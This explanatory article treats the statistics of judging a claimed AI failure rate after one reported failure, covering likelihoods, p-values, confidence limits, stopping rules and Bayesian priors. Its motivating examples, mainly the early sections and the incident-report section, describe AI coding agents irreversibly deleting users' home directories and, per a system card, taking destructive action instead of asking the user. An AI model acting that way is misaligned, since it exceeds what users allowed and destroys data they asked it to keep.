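# How much one observed AI failure should change belief in a claimed failure rate when the number of trials is uncertain

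## The claim, the reported failure and the number of trials

An AI system's failure rate is the probability that it fails in a particular way on a single use. Developers sometimes claim that this rate is very low, and users sometimes report a failure. How much one report should change belief in the developer's figure depends largely on how many times the system could have failed, which outsiders seldom know.

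Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer by running commands and changing files. The developer claims that in at most 1 task out of 100,000, the agent will destroy data it was told to keep. A user then reports that the agent has destroyed such data.

The example is invented, but it has a close real counterpart. In the summer of 2026, two developers complained publicly that GPT-5.6, a model from OpenAI, had irreversibly deleted their files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports the company's reply that the deletions had occurred "in a handful" of cases, happen extremely rarely, and should not happen at all. Before release, OpenAI had written in the model's system card (its published safety report) that GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, "though absolute rates remain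 low". Nobody can check "extremely rarely" or "low" against a count of failures, but the developer in the invented example gives a number.

A single failure disproves a claim of "never", but a rate of 1 in 100,000 implies about ten failures in a million tasks, each of which will harm somebody. OpenAI's reply combined a claim about frequency ("extremely rarely"), which may be consistent with one more deletion, with a standard for what is acceptable ("should not happen at all"), which any deletion breaches. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a professor who also lost a year of lecture notes to an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. That loss is just as bad whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

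### Trials and rates

A *trial* is one opportunity for the failure to occur. In the example, it is a task in which the agent can delete files and has been told to keep some of them. A task that only asks the agent to explain a line of code, with no access to the disk, is not a trial. The *number of trials*, n, is the denominator of the failure rate, p. The *claimed rate*, p0, is the developer's figure for p, here 1 in 100,000.

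Deciding what counts as a trial requires some knowledge of how the failure happens. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an explanation from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux of how the GPT-5.6 deletions happened. Most commonly, the user had turned on full access and was running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without a sandbox, the barrier that confines a program to certain files. The model then tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and deleted the personal folder by mistake. This accident was unlikely in a sandboxed session, so counting such sessions as trials gives a rate that is too low for the people actually at risk.

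The standard arithmetic also assumes that every trial has the same failure probability and that trials do not influence one another. In real use, the probability varies. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare failures in AI models, discusses the probability that a language model breaks its safety policy in one turn of conversation, given that a certain fraction of its users are trying to make it do so. If that fraction doubles, the rate can rise even though the model has not changed. A claimed rate is therefore an average over some population of uses, but the simple formulas treat it as the probability of failure in each use.

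### The probability of exactly one failure

Suppose the agent goes through n trials. The chance that it fails on one particular trial and gets through all the others is p × (1 − p)^(n−1). The failure could have fallen on any of the n trials, so

P(exactly one failure) = n p (1 − p)^(n−1).

This is the binomial formula for a single event. When p is small, (1 − p)^(n−1) is very nearly e^(−np), and the formula shortens to

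P(exactly one failure) ≈ np e^(−np),

which is the Poisson formula. Only the product np remains in it. This product is the number of *expected failures*, the average count over many runs of the same length. For the four cases in the table, the two formulas agree to within one part in 20,000.

| Trials (n) | Expected failures at the claimed rate (np0) | No failure | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
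| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.05% | 0.47% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.045% | 99.95% |

If the agent has done 1,000 tasks of the relevant kind, the chance of a failure at the developer's claimed rate is one in a hundred, so some suspicion of the claim is reasonable. If it has done 100,000, the expected number of failures at that rate is one, and exactly one failure is as likely as none.

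In the last row, exactly one failure in a million trials is very improbable at the claimed rate, about 1 chance in 2,200, but this does not count against the developer. The claimed rate implies ten failures on average, so a single failure, taken at face value, suggests that the agent is safer than the developer said. The words "at most" in the claim allow for that. A small probability in the "exactly one" column therefore does not show whether the true failure rate is higher or lower than claimed. This is one reason why the usual significance test uses the chance of *at least* one failure.

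Taking the report at face value may also be a mistake. The formula applies to a report only under *complete reporting*, the condition that every failure in the n trials would have been noticed and reported. If a million tasks led to a single complaint, many people would sooner suspect that other victims had not complained than believe that only one task had failed.

By the same arithmetic, even a large test with no failures establishes little at rates this low. OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the invented developer ran 54,000 trials, the claimed rate would give 0.54 expected failures and a 58% chance of seeing none. An agent with twice the claimed rate would still have about a one-in-three chance of showing no failures.

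According to *SCARCE*, estimating a probability near 1 in 100,000 with 10% relative error takes around ten million independent runs of the model. Ten million runs at that rate yield about 100 failures, and a count of that size typically varies by its square root, 10, or 10%. When the expected count is one, the typical variation is as large as the count itself, so a single failure provides very little data about the rate.

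### The same formula as a likelihood

So far the failure rate p has stayed fixed while n varied. After a report of a failure, people usually want to know which failure rates fit it. To find out, they can hold n fixed and treat n p (1 − p)^(n−1) as a function of p. This function, called the *likelihood*, gives the probability of the report for each possible failure rate.

The likelihood is low when p is tiny, since a failure would then be a surprise. It is low again when p is large, since the other n − 1 trials would hardly all have gone well. In between it has a single peak, where the proportional gain from making the one failure more probable, 1/p, equals the proportional loss from making the successes less probable, (n − 1)/(1 − p). Solving that equation gives

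p = 1/n.

One failure in 1,000 trials therefore best fits a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the developer's figure. With 10,000 trials, the best fit is ten times the claimed rate. With 100,000 it equals the claimed rate, and with a million it is a tenth of the claimed rate. The user's account of the lost files could be the same in all four cases.

Cook reaches the same estimate in *First time seeing a rare event*, using the example of two-tailed dogs. Someone who has looked at thousands of dogs and never seen one with two tails has a point estimate of zero. If the Nth dog has two tails, the estimate jumps to 1/N. Cook's observer sees the event on the last observation, whereas the agent's failure could have come anywhere in the run, so the probability in Cook's case is p (1 − p)^(N−1), without the factor n in front. That factor does not depend on p, so the likelihood curve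 has the same shape and peak in both cases, and anyone who reasons from the likelihood alone will draw the same conclusion from both. Frequentists may not, because their methods also consider results that could have occurred but did not, and these depend on when the observer meant to stop counting.

The peak is the best-fitting rate, but after one failure the rates around it fit nearly as well. The approximate formula depends only on np, so the "exactly one" column of the table applies to any n and p with the same product. At the peak, where np = 1, the report's probability is about 37%. At a rate ten times lower it is 9%, about a quarter of the peak value. At a rate ten times higher it is 0.045%, about 800 times lower than at the peak. So if the count is complete, one failure is much stronger evidence against rates far above 1/n than against rates far below it, though people who hear of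 an accident tend to expect the reverse.

### From the likelihood to a degree of belief

The probability that the developer is right depends on both the likelihood and what else people know about the agent, so a rate can fit the report well and still be hard to believe. Bayesian statistics represents this other knowledge as a *prior*, the distribution of belief over failure rates before the report. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood to give the *posterior*, the distribution of belief after the report.

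With only two candidate rates the theorem takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the report under the rival rate ÷ probability of the report under the claimed rate).

Suppose the *rival rate*, p1, is 1 in 1,000, and a customer starts out 99% confident in the claimed rate and gives the rival the remaining 1%, so the prior odds on the rival are 1 to 99. One failure then occurs in 1,000 trials. The probability of this result is 36.8% under the rival and 0.99% under the claim, so the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two, is about 37. The posterior odds are 37 to 99, which puts the probability of the rival at about 27%. The customer should now be much less confident in the claimed rate but still think it is probably right. A customer who had started at even odds would end up 97% sure of the rival after the same report and number of trials.

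Frequentists treat the failure rate as fixed but unknown. Without using a prior, they calculate how often n trials would produce at least one failure if the claim were true. Bayesians use the report and their prior beliefs to calculate how probable each failure rate is. Both need a value for n or a method that works without one.

### What a bare incident report leaves out

Incident reports can give enough detail about what went wrong for an engineer to start on a fix. *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, covers one of the GPT-5.6 deletions. The investor Matt Shumer had set a Codex agent to a cleanup task in its high-autonomy "Ultra" mode. A subordinate agent, there to review the work, reportedly misread $HOME and ran a command to delete Shumer's entire home directory. Shumer stopped the process after it had removed most of the files.

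The description does not give the number of trials, and it is unclear which trials to count. They might be Shumer's own tasks, every task in Ultra mode, or every task that any customer ran with full access and no sandbox. The first choice could easily give an n in the hundreds and the last an n in the millions, and the best-fitting rates would then differ by a factor of thousands. Shumer's own tasks are a poor denominator if people are looking at Shumer only because the files disappeared.

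The number of known failures also depends on whether people notice and report them. Shumer noticed the deletion while it was running and then told the public. Somebody who lost a few old folders might not notice for months, or might blame a colleague. Sottiaux said, in the statement Willison reproduced, that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". The Decoder described these as a handful of cases. The number of reports equals the number of cases only if every deletion led to a report.

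The remaining unknown is what people had reason to believe beforehand, which no incident report can establish because it differs from reader to reader. Someone who knew only that the deletions were supposed to be extremely rare might have been quite confident that the rate was low. Someone who had read the system card would have been less confident, because The Decoder reports that the card already documented that the model could look for a way around an obstacle and take destructive action instead of asking the user.

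## Frequentist tests and intervals for one failure

A frequentist chooses a rule before seeing the result and works out how often it goes wrong. One such rule is to reject the claimed failure rate if a result at least as bad as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time under that rate. If the claim is true, this rule rejects it at most 5% of the time. The calculation uses no prior, so people who disagree about whether to trust the developer can still agree on this error rate. Similarly, a 95% confidence interval method produces a range that contains the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

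The test does not use the regulator's opinion of a developer, which makes it very attractive to a regulator who must judge many developers by one published rule. A developer whose claim fails the test cannot blame the result on the regulator's low opinion of the company.

The guarantee requires independent trials with a constant failure rate, complete reporting and a known n. The calculations below assume all of these.

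### The p-value after one failure

The *p-value* is the probability, if the claim is true, of at least as many failures as the tester observed. After one failure, that covers every result except a clean run. A clean run has probability (1 − p0)^n, so

p-value = 1 − (1 − p0)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np0).

The developer claimed a failure rate of *at most* 1 in 100,000. The calculation uses exactly 1 in 100,000, which favors the developer because any lower rate would make a failure less probable.

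| Trials (n) | p-value after one failure | Failures needed to reject at 5% | Chance of rejecting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.095 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99995 | 16 | 4.9% |

To find where one failure stops being enough, set the p-value equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.95) / ln(1 − p0) ≈ 0.0513 / p0.

The claim implies an average of one failure per 100,000 tasks. A single failure is enough to reject it at the 5% level if the agent has done at most 5,129 relevant tasks, roughly a twentieth of that number, and at the 1% level if it has done at most 1,005.

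The last column of the table is below 5% throughout because failures come in whole numbers. With 10,000 trials, rejecting after one failure would reject a true claim 9.5% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, so the test requires at least two failures. That lowers the chance of rejecting a true claim to 0.5%. This protects the developer more than the nominal 5% suggests, but it leaves users less protected from bad agents. If the true rate were ten times the claimed one, 10,000 trials would produce two or more failures only 26% of the time.

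### Exact limits for the failure rate

A p-value concerns one claimed rate. A confidence interval collects all the rates that a test would not reject, and for counts of failures the standard version is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the rate at which one or more failures would have a probability of only 2.5%:

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.025/n.

Its upper limit is the rate at which one failure or none would have a probability of only 2.5%. If m stands for the expected failures np, the condition is

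(1 + m) e^(−m) = 0.025, which gives m ≈ 5.57 and p ≈ 5.57/n.

Someone who needs only an upper limit on the failure rate can put the whole 5% on the upper side. The condition becomes (1 + m) e^(−m) = 0.05, and the limit drops to 4.74/n.

| Trials (n), one failure | Lower limit (two-sided) | Upper limit (two-sided) | Upper limit (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 39,500 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 211 |
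| 10,000 | 1 in 395,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 2,110 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3.95 million | 1 in 17,900 | 1 in 21,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 39.5 million | 1 in 179,000 | 1 in 211,000 |

The upper two-sided limit is about 220 times the lower one. Knowing n exactly moves both limits up or down but does not reduce this ratio.

With 1,000 trials, the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 is below the range, so the agent seems to fail more often than the developer said. With a million trials, the claimed rate is above the range, so the agent seems to fail less often. In the two middle rows, the claimed rate is within the range.

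The two-sided interval and the one-sided test can disagree. After one failure in 4,000 trials, the p-value is 0.039, which rejects the claim, but the interval starts at about 1 in 158,000 and so includes the claimed rate. They differ because the interval's 5% error rate is split evenly between the possibilities that the agent is safer or worse than claimed, while the test's 5% applies only to the possibility that it is worse. An assessor should choose between them before the failure occurs, because a choice made afterwards can determine whether the claim is rejected.

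### The rule of three

The calculation is simpler for an agent that has not yet failed. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which n trials without a failure would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

This *rule of three* came into wide use through medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues complained that the boom in keyhole surgery had brought claims of zero deaths and even zero complications. For series of more than 30 patients, they recommended reading such a claim as a maximum risk of 3/n. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can therefore rule out a death rate above 1% at 95% confidence.

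*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests in which evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If it gives none to 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%.

A single harmful answer among the 520 would have raised the limit only to about 0.91%. In general, the first failure raises the one-sided upper limit by 58%, from 3.0/n to 4.74/n. Someone who was already using 3/n has much less to revise than someone who took the clean record to mean a rate of zero.

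The lower limit changes more. With no failures, it is zero however long the run. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a serious limitation of the Clopper–Pearson method for language models, because the limit may stay at zero for a huge number of samples when a harm is rare. The first failure raises the lower limit to 0.025/n. This is a very weak bound, but it excludes the claimed rate when n is below about 2,530.

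Cook gives different limits for a first occurrence on the Nth observation: roughly 0.1/N to 4.7/N. For one two-tailed dog in 100,000, that is 1.07 to 46.7 per million, while the exact confidence limits are 0.25 and 55.7 per million. Cook calls the range a "confidence interval", but it is a Bayesian interval based on a prior that gives more weight to rates near zero and near one. It is therefore not guaranteed to cover the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Cook's 4.7 is close to the one-sided limit of 4.74 by coincidence, because Cook's method leaves 2.5% above the upper end and the one-sided limit leaves 5%.

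### Testing until the first failure

The limits above assume that somebody fixed n in advance, as when a developer runs a suite of 10,000 tasks and then counts the failures. A tester might instead run the agent until it first destroys something. If in both cases the only failure comes on task 10,000, the two logs are identical, with 9,999 successes and then a failure.

The p-value against the claim is also the same when testing continues until the first failure. In that design, an earlier failure is stronger evidence against the claim, so the p-value is the probability that the first failure comes on trial n or sooner. This happens exactly when the first n trials include at least one failure, so the probability is again 1 − (1 − p0)^n. The lower confidence limit comes from the same expression, so it does not change either.

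The upper limit does change. It depends on the probability of a result at least as *good* as the one observed. With n fixed, one failure or none would count. With testing until the first failure, the equally good or better results are those in which the failure comes on trial n or later, and for that the agent only has to get through the first n − 1 trials. Setting (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3.0/(n − 1),

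which is the rule of three applied to the clean run before the failure.

Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* checked this by simulation. A program inspected products one by one until it found a defect, then took 3 divided by the number of good products as the upper limit on the defect rate. It repeated this 10,000 times for each of three true defect rates, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. About 95% of the intervals contained the true rate, matching the intended coverage.

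Suppose a customer will buy the agent only if the evidence rules out failure rates above 1 in 2,500, and the agent first fails on task 10,000. If the tester had planned to run 10,000 tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 2,110, so the customer doesn't buy. If the tester had planned to stop at the first failure, the limit is about 1 in 3,340 and the customer buys, even though the agent did the same things in both cases.

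### Whether the tester's intentions should matter

Many Bayesians regard such a result as absurd. The likelihoods under the two designs differ only by the factor n, which cancels in Bayes' theorem, so both designs lead to the same posterior. They therefore hold that what the tester planned to do if the agent had behaved differently is not evidence about the agent's failure rate.

Wiekvoet's *Trial until first succes* analyzes one success in six attempts. Against the hypothesis of a 50% success rate, the one-sided p-value is 10.9% if the plan was to make six attempts and 3.1% if it was to stop at the first success. Only the second plan leads to rejecting the hypothesis at the 5% level. Wiekvoet then fitted a Bayesian model to each version by simulation and got average success rates of 0.209 and 0.218. The exact answer is 0.214 for both, so the difference is simulation noise.

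The *likelihood principle* holds that all the evidence a result carries about an unknown rate is in its likelihood. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) concludes that how or when data collection ended should not matter, provided that the stopping rule does not depend on the unknown rate. According to *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024), Allan Birnbaum showed in 1962 that the principle follows from two non-Bayesian ideas that many frequentists accept. One is that a summary which keeps all the information about the rate is as good as the full data. The other is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the one actually run counts. Anyone who accepts Birnbaum's theorem has to give up p-values and confidence intervals as measures of evidence. Some statisticians and philosophers dispute the proof, and Birnbaum himself later abandoned the principle because it conflicted with limiting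 the probability of seriously misleading conclusions.

Frequentists appeal to that probability in reply. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, writing on her blog Error Statistics (2013), argues that the stopping rule matters because it changes how probable it is that a persistent experimenter will find evidence against a true hypothesis. In the running example, a critic might watch the agent continuously and announce a refutation as soon as the ordinary p-value drops below 5%. The critic succeeds if the first failure comes within 5,129 tasks, the second within about 35,500 or the third within about 81,800. If the developer's claim is true, the chance that at least one of these happens is 11%, more than double the nominal 5% error rate, and it keeps growing if the critic waits for a fourth and fifth failure.

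Mistaking the design can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose a developer fixes n in advance but, after one failure, reports the smaller upper limit of 3.0/(n − 1). If the true rate is slightly above 3/n, the reported limit will be too low whenever the run yields at most one failure, which happens about 20% of the time rather than the stated error rate of 5%.

Both sides are right, but about different questions. The agent's behaviour is the same whatever the tester intended, and a reporting policy can still mislead people more often than its stated error rate. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) sets out a method whose results depend on the stopping rule, and is "unapologetic" about breaking the likelihood principle. It argues that a method which ignores a known stopping rule must allow for every possible rule, and so gives wider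 ranges than necessary. If nobody knows the rule, the paper accepts that allowance. An assessor who cannot tell which of the two designs produced a failure can follow the same advice by using 4.74/n as the upper limit. If the tester stopped at the first failure, this limit will cover the true rate about 99% of the time.

Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2013) points out that a rule that ends sampling on an extreme result biases the sample towards extreme estimates, for Bayesians and frequentists alike. Testing until the first failure is such a rule. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and many testers each stop at their first failure, their best-fitting rates (1/n, where n is the number of trials a tester ran) will average about 11.5 times the true rate. Most of the excess comes from the few testers who happen to see a failure early.

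Newer frequentist methods resolve much of the dispute, because their guarantees hold whenever the tester stops. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for comparing two versions of a product, describes one that uses Bayes factors. If an experimenter rejects a hypothesis only when the Bayes factor against it exceeds 1/0.05, or 20, the chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis is at most 5%, however often the experimenter checks the data. One failure in 1,000 trials is enough to reject the claimed rate in favor of a rival rate of 1 in 1,000, since the Bayes factor is about 37, as long as the assessor chose the rival before seeing the data.

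A tester with this freedom still has to decide when to stop. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), on surveys that ask people to choose between alternatives with varying features, distinguishes stopping at statistical significance from stopping once the estimate is precise enough. It also describes combining the two rules, so that a study doesn't end when an effect has only just become significant and is still poorly measured. One failure in 5,000 tasks is such a result, since the p-value is 0.049 and the rate could be anywhere between 1 in 197,000 and 1 in 900.

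The stopping rule doesn't change the p-value, and it changes the upper limit by a factor of only about 1.6. The number of trials behind a public complaint may be uncertain by a factor of thousands, so that uncertainty can matter far more than the stopping rule in judging a real incident.

### Rejection, non-rejection and belief

A p-value is the probability of seeing at least as many failures as were observed if the claim is true. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on a prior. One failure in 1,000 trials gives a p-value of 0.01, yet the customer who began 99% confident in the claim should still think it about 73% likely to be true after that result. The test still has its stated error rate, since with 1,000 trials it rejects only about 1% of true claims, but that rate does not guarantee that most rejected claims are false.

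A small p-value may not favour a particular rival failure rate over the claimed one. One failure in 5,000 trials rejects the claim at the 5% level, yet that result is slightly more probable under the claim than under a rate of 1 in 1,000.

A confidence interval can be misread in the same way. The 95% describes how often the method, over many uses, produces an interval that contains the true failure rate, not the probability that this agent's failure rate lies between these two limits.

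Failing to reject the claim is weak evidence for it, because agents that fail more often than claimed often pass the test. Over 100,000 trials, an agent with twice the claimed rate would show the four failures needed for rejection only about one time in seven. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates a similar risk for StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. A model that complies with 1 in 1,000 such requests has a 73% chance of complying with none of the 313. The p-value of 0.63 after one failure in 100,000 trials therefore shows only that the failure was unsurprising under the claim. It would have been even less surprising at twice the claimed rate, and the one-sided upper limit for that result is nearly five times the claimed rate.

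To support the claim, a frequentist would want an upper limit below 1 in 100,000. That takes about 474,000 trials after one failure, compared with about 300,000 after none. So one failure refutes the claim if n is below about 5,130 and supports it if n is above about 474,000. In between, the frequentist should draw no conclusion.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a Bayesian paper on events that have not yet occurred, warns that using the upper limit to be safe can backfire when the limit goes into further calculations. After one failure in 1,000 tasks, a customer planning 10,000 more would plan for 47 deletions at the one-sided limit, against ten at the best-fitting rate. The customer might then turn down a useful agent, or keep a worse one whose limit is lower only because it was tested for longer. Engineers who assess nuclear plants instead carry a whole distribution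 of uncertainty for each component through a model of the plant, as Atwood, LaChance and colleagues (2003) describe in *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. A pair of confidence limits does not supply such a distribution, because it does not show how probable the rates between them are.

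## Bayesian estimates of the rate after one failure

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability distribution for the failure rate, which a pair of confidence limits does not. It needs a prior over all possible failure rates, as well as a known number of trials and complete reporting.

For rare failures the most convenient prior is the *gamma distribution*. Its height at a failure rate p is proportional to

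p^(a−1) e^(−bp).

One can think of a and b as describing an imaginary earlier test with a failures in b trials, though a need not be a whole number. The mean of the distribution is a/b.

The likelihood of one failure in n trials is proportional to p e^(−np). Multiplying the prior by it gives p^a e^(−(b+n)p), which is another gamma distribution, with a + 1 in place of a and b + n in place of b. The update simply adds the new record to the imaginary one, and the mean moves from

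a/b to (a + 1)/(b + n).

When failures are too common for the Poisson approximation, analysts describe the failure rate with a beta distribution, treating prior belief as α imaginary failures and β imaginary successes. After one failure in n trials, the mean of the distribution moves from α/(α + β) to (α + 1)/(α + β + n).

*Posterior mean* (2026) rewrites the beta result as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. Each is weighted by the size of its record, which is α + β for the prior and n for the real tasks. In the gamma version, b replaces α + β, so a prior with b = 100,000 counts a hundred times as much as 1,000 real tasks.

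### The break-even point and the largest possible rise

Dividing the new mean by the old one separates the effect of the failure from the effect of the trials:

new mean ÷ old mean = (1 + 1/a) × b/(b + n).

If all n trials had succeeded, only the second factor would apply and the estimate would fall. One failure multiplies that lower estimate by 1 + 1/a, whatever n is.

Two results follow. The product is above 1 only if b is greater than a × n, or

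n < b/a.

Since b/a is 1 divided by the prior mean, one failure raises the estimated rate only if it came in fewer trials than the analyst expected to need for one failure. Because b/(b + n) is always below 1, the estimate can rise by at most a factor of 1 + 1/a, even if the agent fails on its first task.

Suppose a customer's prior for the agent has a = 1 and b = 100,000. Its mean is then the claimed rate, 1 in 100,000, and the customer believes there is a 63% probability that the true rate is no higher. After the failure, this probability becomes 1 − (1 + x) e^(−x), where x = (b + n) × p0.

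| Trials (n) | Estimate after no failures, per 100,000 | Estimate after one failure, per 100,000 | Probability that the claim holds after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 99.98% |

In each row, the estimate after one failure is twice what it would have been after none. It is above the starting value of 1.00 only in the first two rows.

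If the failure occurred in 1,000 trials, the best-fitting rate is 100 per 100,000, but the customer's estimate rises only from 1 per 100,000 to about 2. Over 10,000 more tasks, this customer would expect 0.2 deletions, with about a 17% chance of at least one. The expected number would be 10 at the best-fitting rate and 47 at the one-sided confidence limit. All three forecasts use the same failure and the same number of trials, but only the customer's also includes the 100,000 imaginary trials from the prior.

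The customer's confidence in the claim falls from 63% to 27%, a much larger change than the rise in the estimate. With 100,000 trials, confidence falls slightly even though the mean doesn't change. The prior gave a lot of probability to rates close to zero, balanced by a little probability on rates several times the claimed one. A failure makes the rates close to zero much less plausible. The probability that the claim holds therefore falls for any n below about 115,000, while the mean rises only for n below 100,000. Budgeting for lost files requires the mean, while deciding whether the developer told the truth requires the probability.

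### Weak and strong priors

Two people can agree that the agent probably fails about once in 100,000 tasks and still react very differently to the report. The table compares their estimates of failures per 100,000 tasks with those of the customer above. All three start at 1.00.

| Trials (n), one failure | Weak prior (a = 0.1, b = 10,000) | Customer's prior (a = 1, b = 100,000) | Strong prior (a = 100, b = 10 million) |
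|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 1.82 | 1.01 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

After one failure in 1,000 trials, the estimate rises tenfold under the weak prior and by 1% under the strong one. However few the trials, one failure can raise it at most elevenfold under the weak prior and by 1% under the strong one. In all three columns, one failure in 100,000 trials leaves the estimate unchanged, because this break-even point depends only on the prior mean.

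Someone with the weak prior may have sounded the most confident of the three, because that prior puts 83% of its weight on rates at or below the claimed one, compared with 51% for the strong prior. But it also leaves a 2.4% chance that the rate is above 1 in 10,000, and the failure makes such rates far more plausible. After one failure in 1,000 trials, the probability that the rate is at or below the claimed one drops from 83% to 8% under the weak prior, but only from 51% to 47% under the strong prior. Someone's confidence in a claim therefore does not show how much one counterexample would reduce it.

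Analysts who don't want to rely on their own prior knowledge often use Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally probable beforehand. After S events in T trials, the estimated chance of an event on the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). For one failure in 1,000 tasks, this is about 1 in 500, a hundred times the customer's estimate.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain that the rule in effect adds one virtual event and one virtual non-event to the data. They warn that the virtual event makes the rule's estimate of the rate too high when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. This warning applies to an agent that has been through serious testing and then fails early in one customer's use.

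Their main complaint is that the answer depends on what the analyst counts as a trial. Two imaginary seismologists have seen no earthquake in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or 52%. Both assume a uniform prior, but a uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade is a different belief from a uniform prior on the chance per year. Two analysts of the agent would disagree in the same way if one counted tasks and the other counted commands. With a gamma prior, they can avoid this by converting b along with n. If each task takes 50 commands, the customer's 100,000 imaginary tasks become 5 million imaginary commands, and the estimated risk per task stays the same.

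Sevilla and Erdil's remedy starts from a gamma prior with a = 0 and b = 0, which does not depend on the choice of unit. After one failure, this prior gives an estimate of 1/n, the best-fitting rate. After no failures, it gives a zero chance of any future event, so they recommend putting the virtual event back. The prior then has a = 1 and b = 0, and the estimate after one failure is 2/n.

With this last prior, there is also a 5% probability that the rate is above 4.74/n, the same value as the one-sided 95% confidence limit. Anyone who reads that limit as a 95% probability that the rate is below 4.74/n is in effect using the prior with a = 1 and b = 0, which means assuming that the developer's tests carry no information.

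### Priors that a gamma distribution cannot describe

The customer's gamma prior gives rates of 1 in 1,000 or higher a probability of e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. Few people have grounds to be that certain about new software. In the earlier two-rate example, the customer gave a rate of 1 in 1,000 a probability of 1%, perhaps because the developer's argument for the low figure could be flawed. After one failure in 1,000 trials, the average estimate in that example rises fourteenfold, from about 2 per 100,000 to 28 per 100,000.

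The largest possible rise has a general form that covers this case. If the agent fails on its first task, Bayes' theorem multiplies the mean of any prior by

1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²,

and every success alongside the failure lowers the result. For a gamma prior the squared ratio is 1/a, which gives the earlier limit. For the customer with the 1% doubt, the limit is a factor of about 25. A small chance of a very high rate adds little to the mean but a great deal to the standard deviation, so it allows a much larger revision.

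With the two-rate prior, a failure stops raising the estimate well before n reaches the earlier break-even point of 1 divided by the prior mean, because a long run with only one failure quickly rules out the higher rate.

Risk engineers often use a lognormal prior, which has a longer tail than the gamma. The logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, and engineers describe the rate's spread by an *error factor*, the 95th percentile divided by the median. Kelly and Smith (2009), in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give the example of a standby pump whose failure probability has a mean of 0.003 and an error factor of 10. With that spread, one failure could raise the mean about sevenfold at most. In their example, the pump does not fail in 36 demands, and the mean falls to 0.0022. They compute this by simulation because no simple formula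 gives the answer.

### A diesel generator that failed to start

The same course includes a realistic problem that closely resembles the agent's. A nuclear plant that loses its outside power supply relies on emergency diesel generators. The prior for the probability that a generator fails to start comes from a study of US commercial reactors and is a beta distribution with α = 0.957 and β = 190. The plant's own generators failed to start once in 75 demands.

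The prior mean is 0.957/190.957, or 0.0050. After the failure it is

(0.957 + 1)/(190.957 + 75) = 0.0074,

which matches the figure in the slides. The plant's raw rate, 1 in 75, is 0.0133. Its 75 demands get 28% of the weight and the industry prior gets the rest. The break-even point is about 200 demands, so a failure within 75 raises the estimate. The rise is 47%, and no number of demands could have made it more than slightly over double.

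| | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Industry prior | 0.0050 | 0.00023 to 0.015 |
| After one failure in 75 demands | 0.0074 | 0.0013 to 0.018 |

The lower end of the interval rises more than fivefold, while the upper end rises by only a fifth. Confidence limits show a similarly uneven change after a first failure. Kelly and Smith write that posterior intervals are generally shorter than prior ones. Here the ratio of the upper end to the lower end does shrink, from about 65 to 14, but the difference between them grows slightly.

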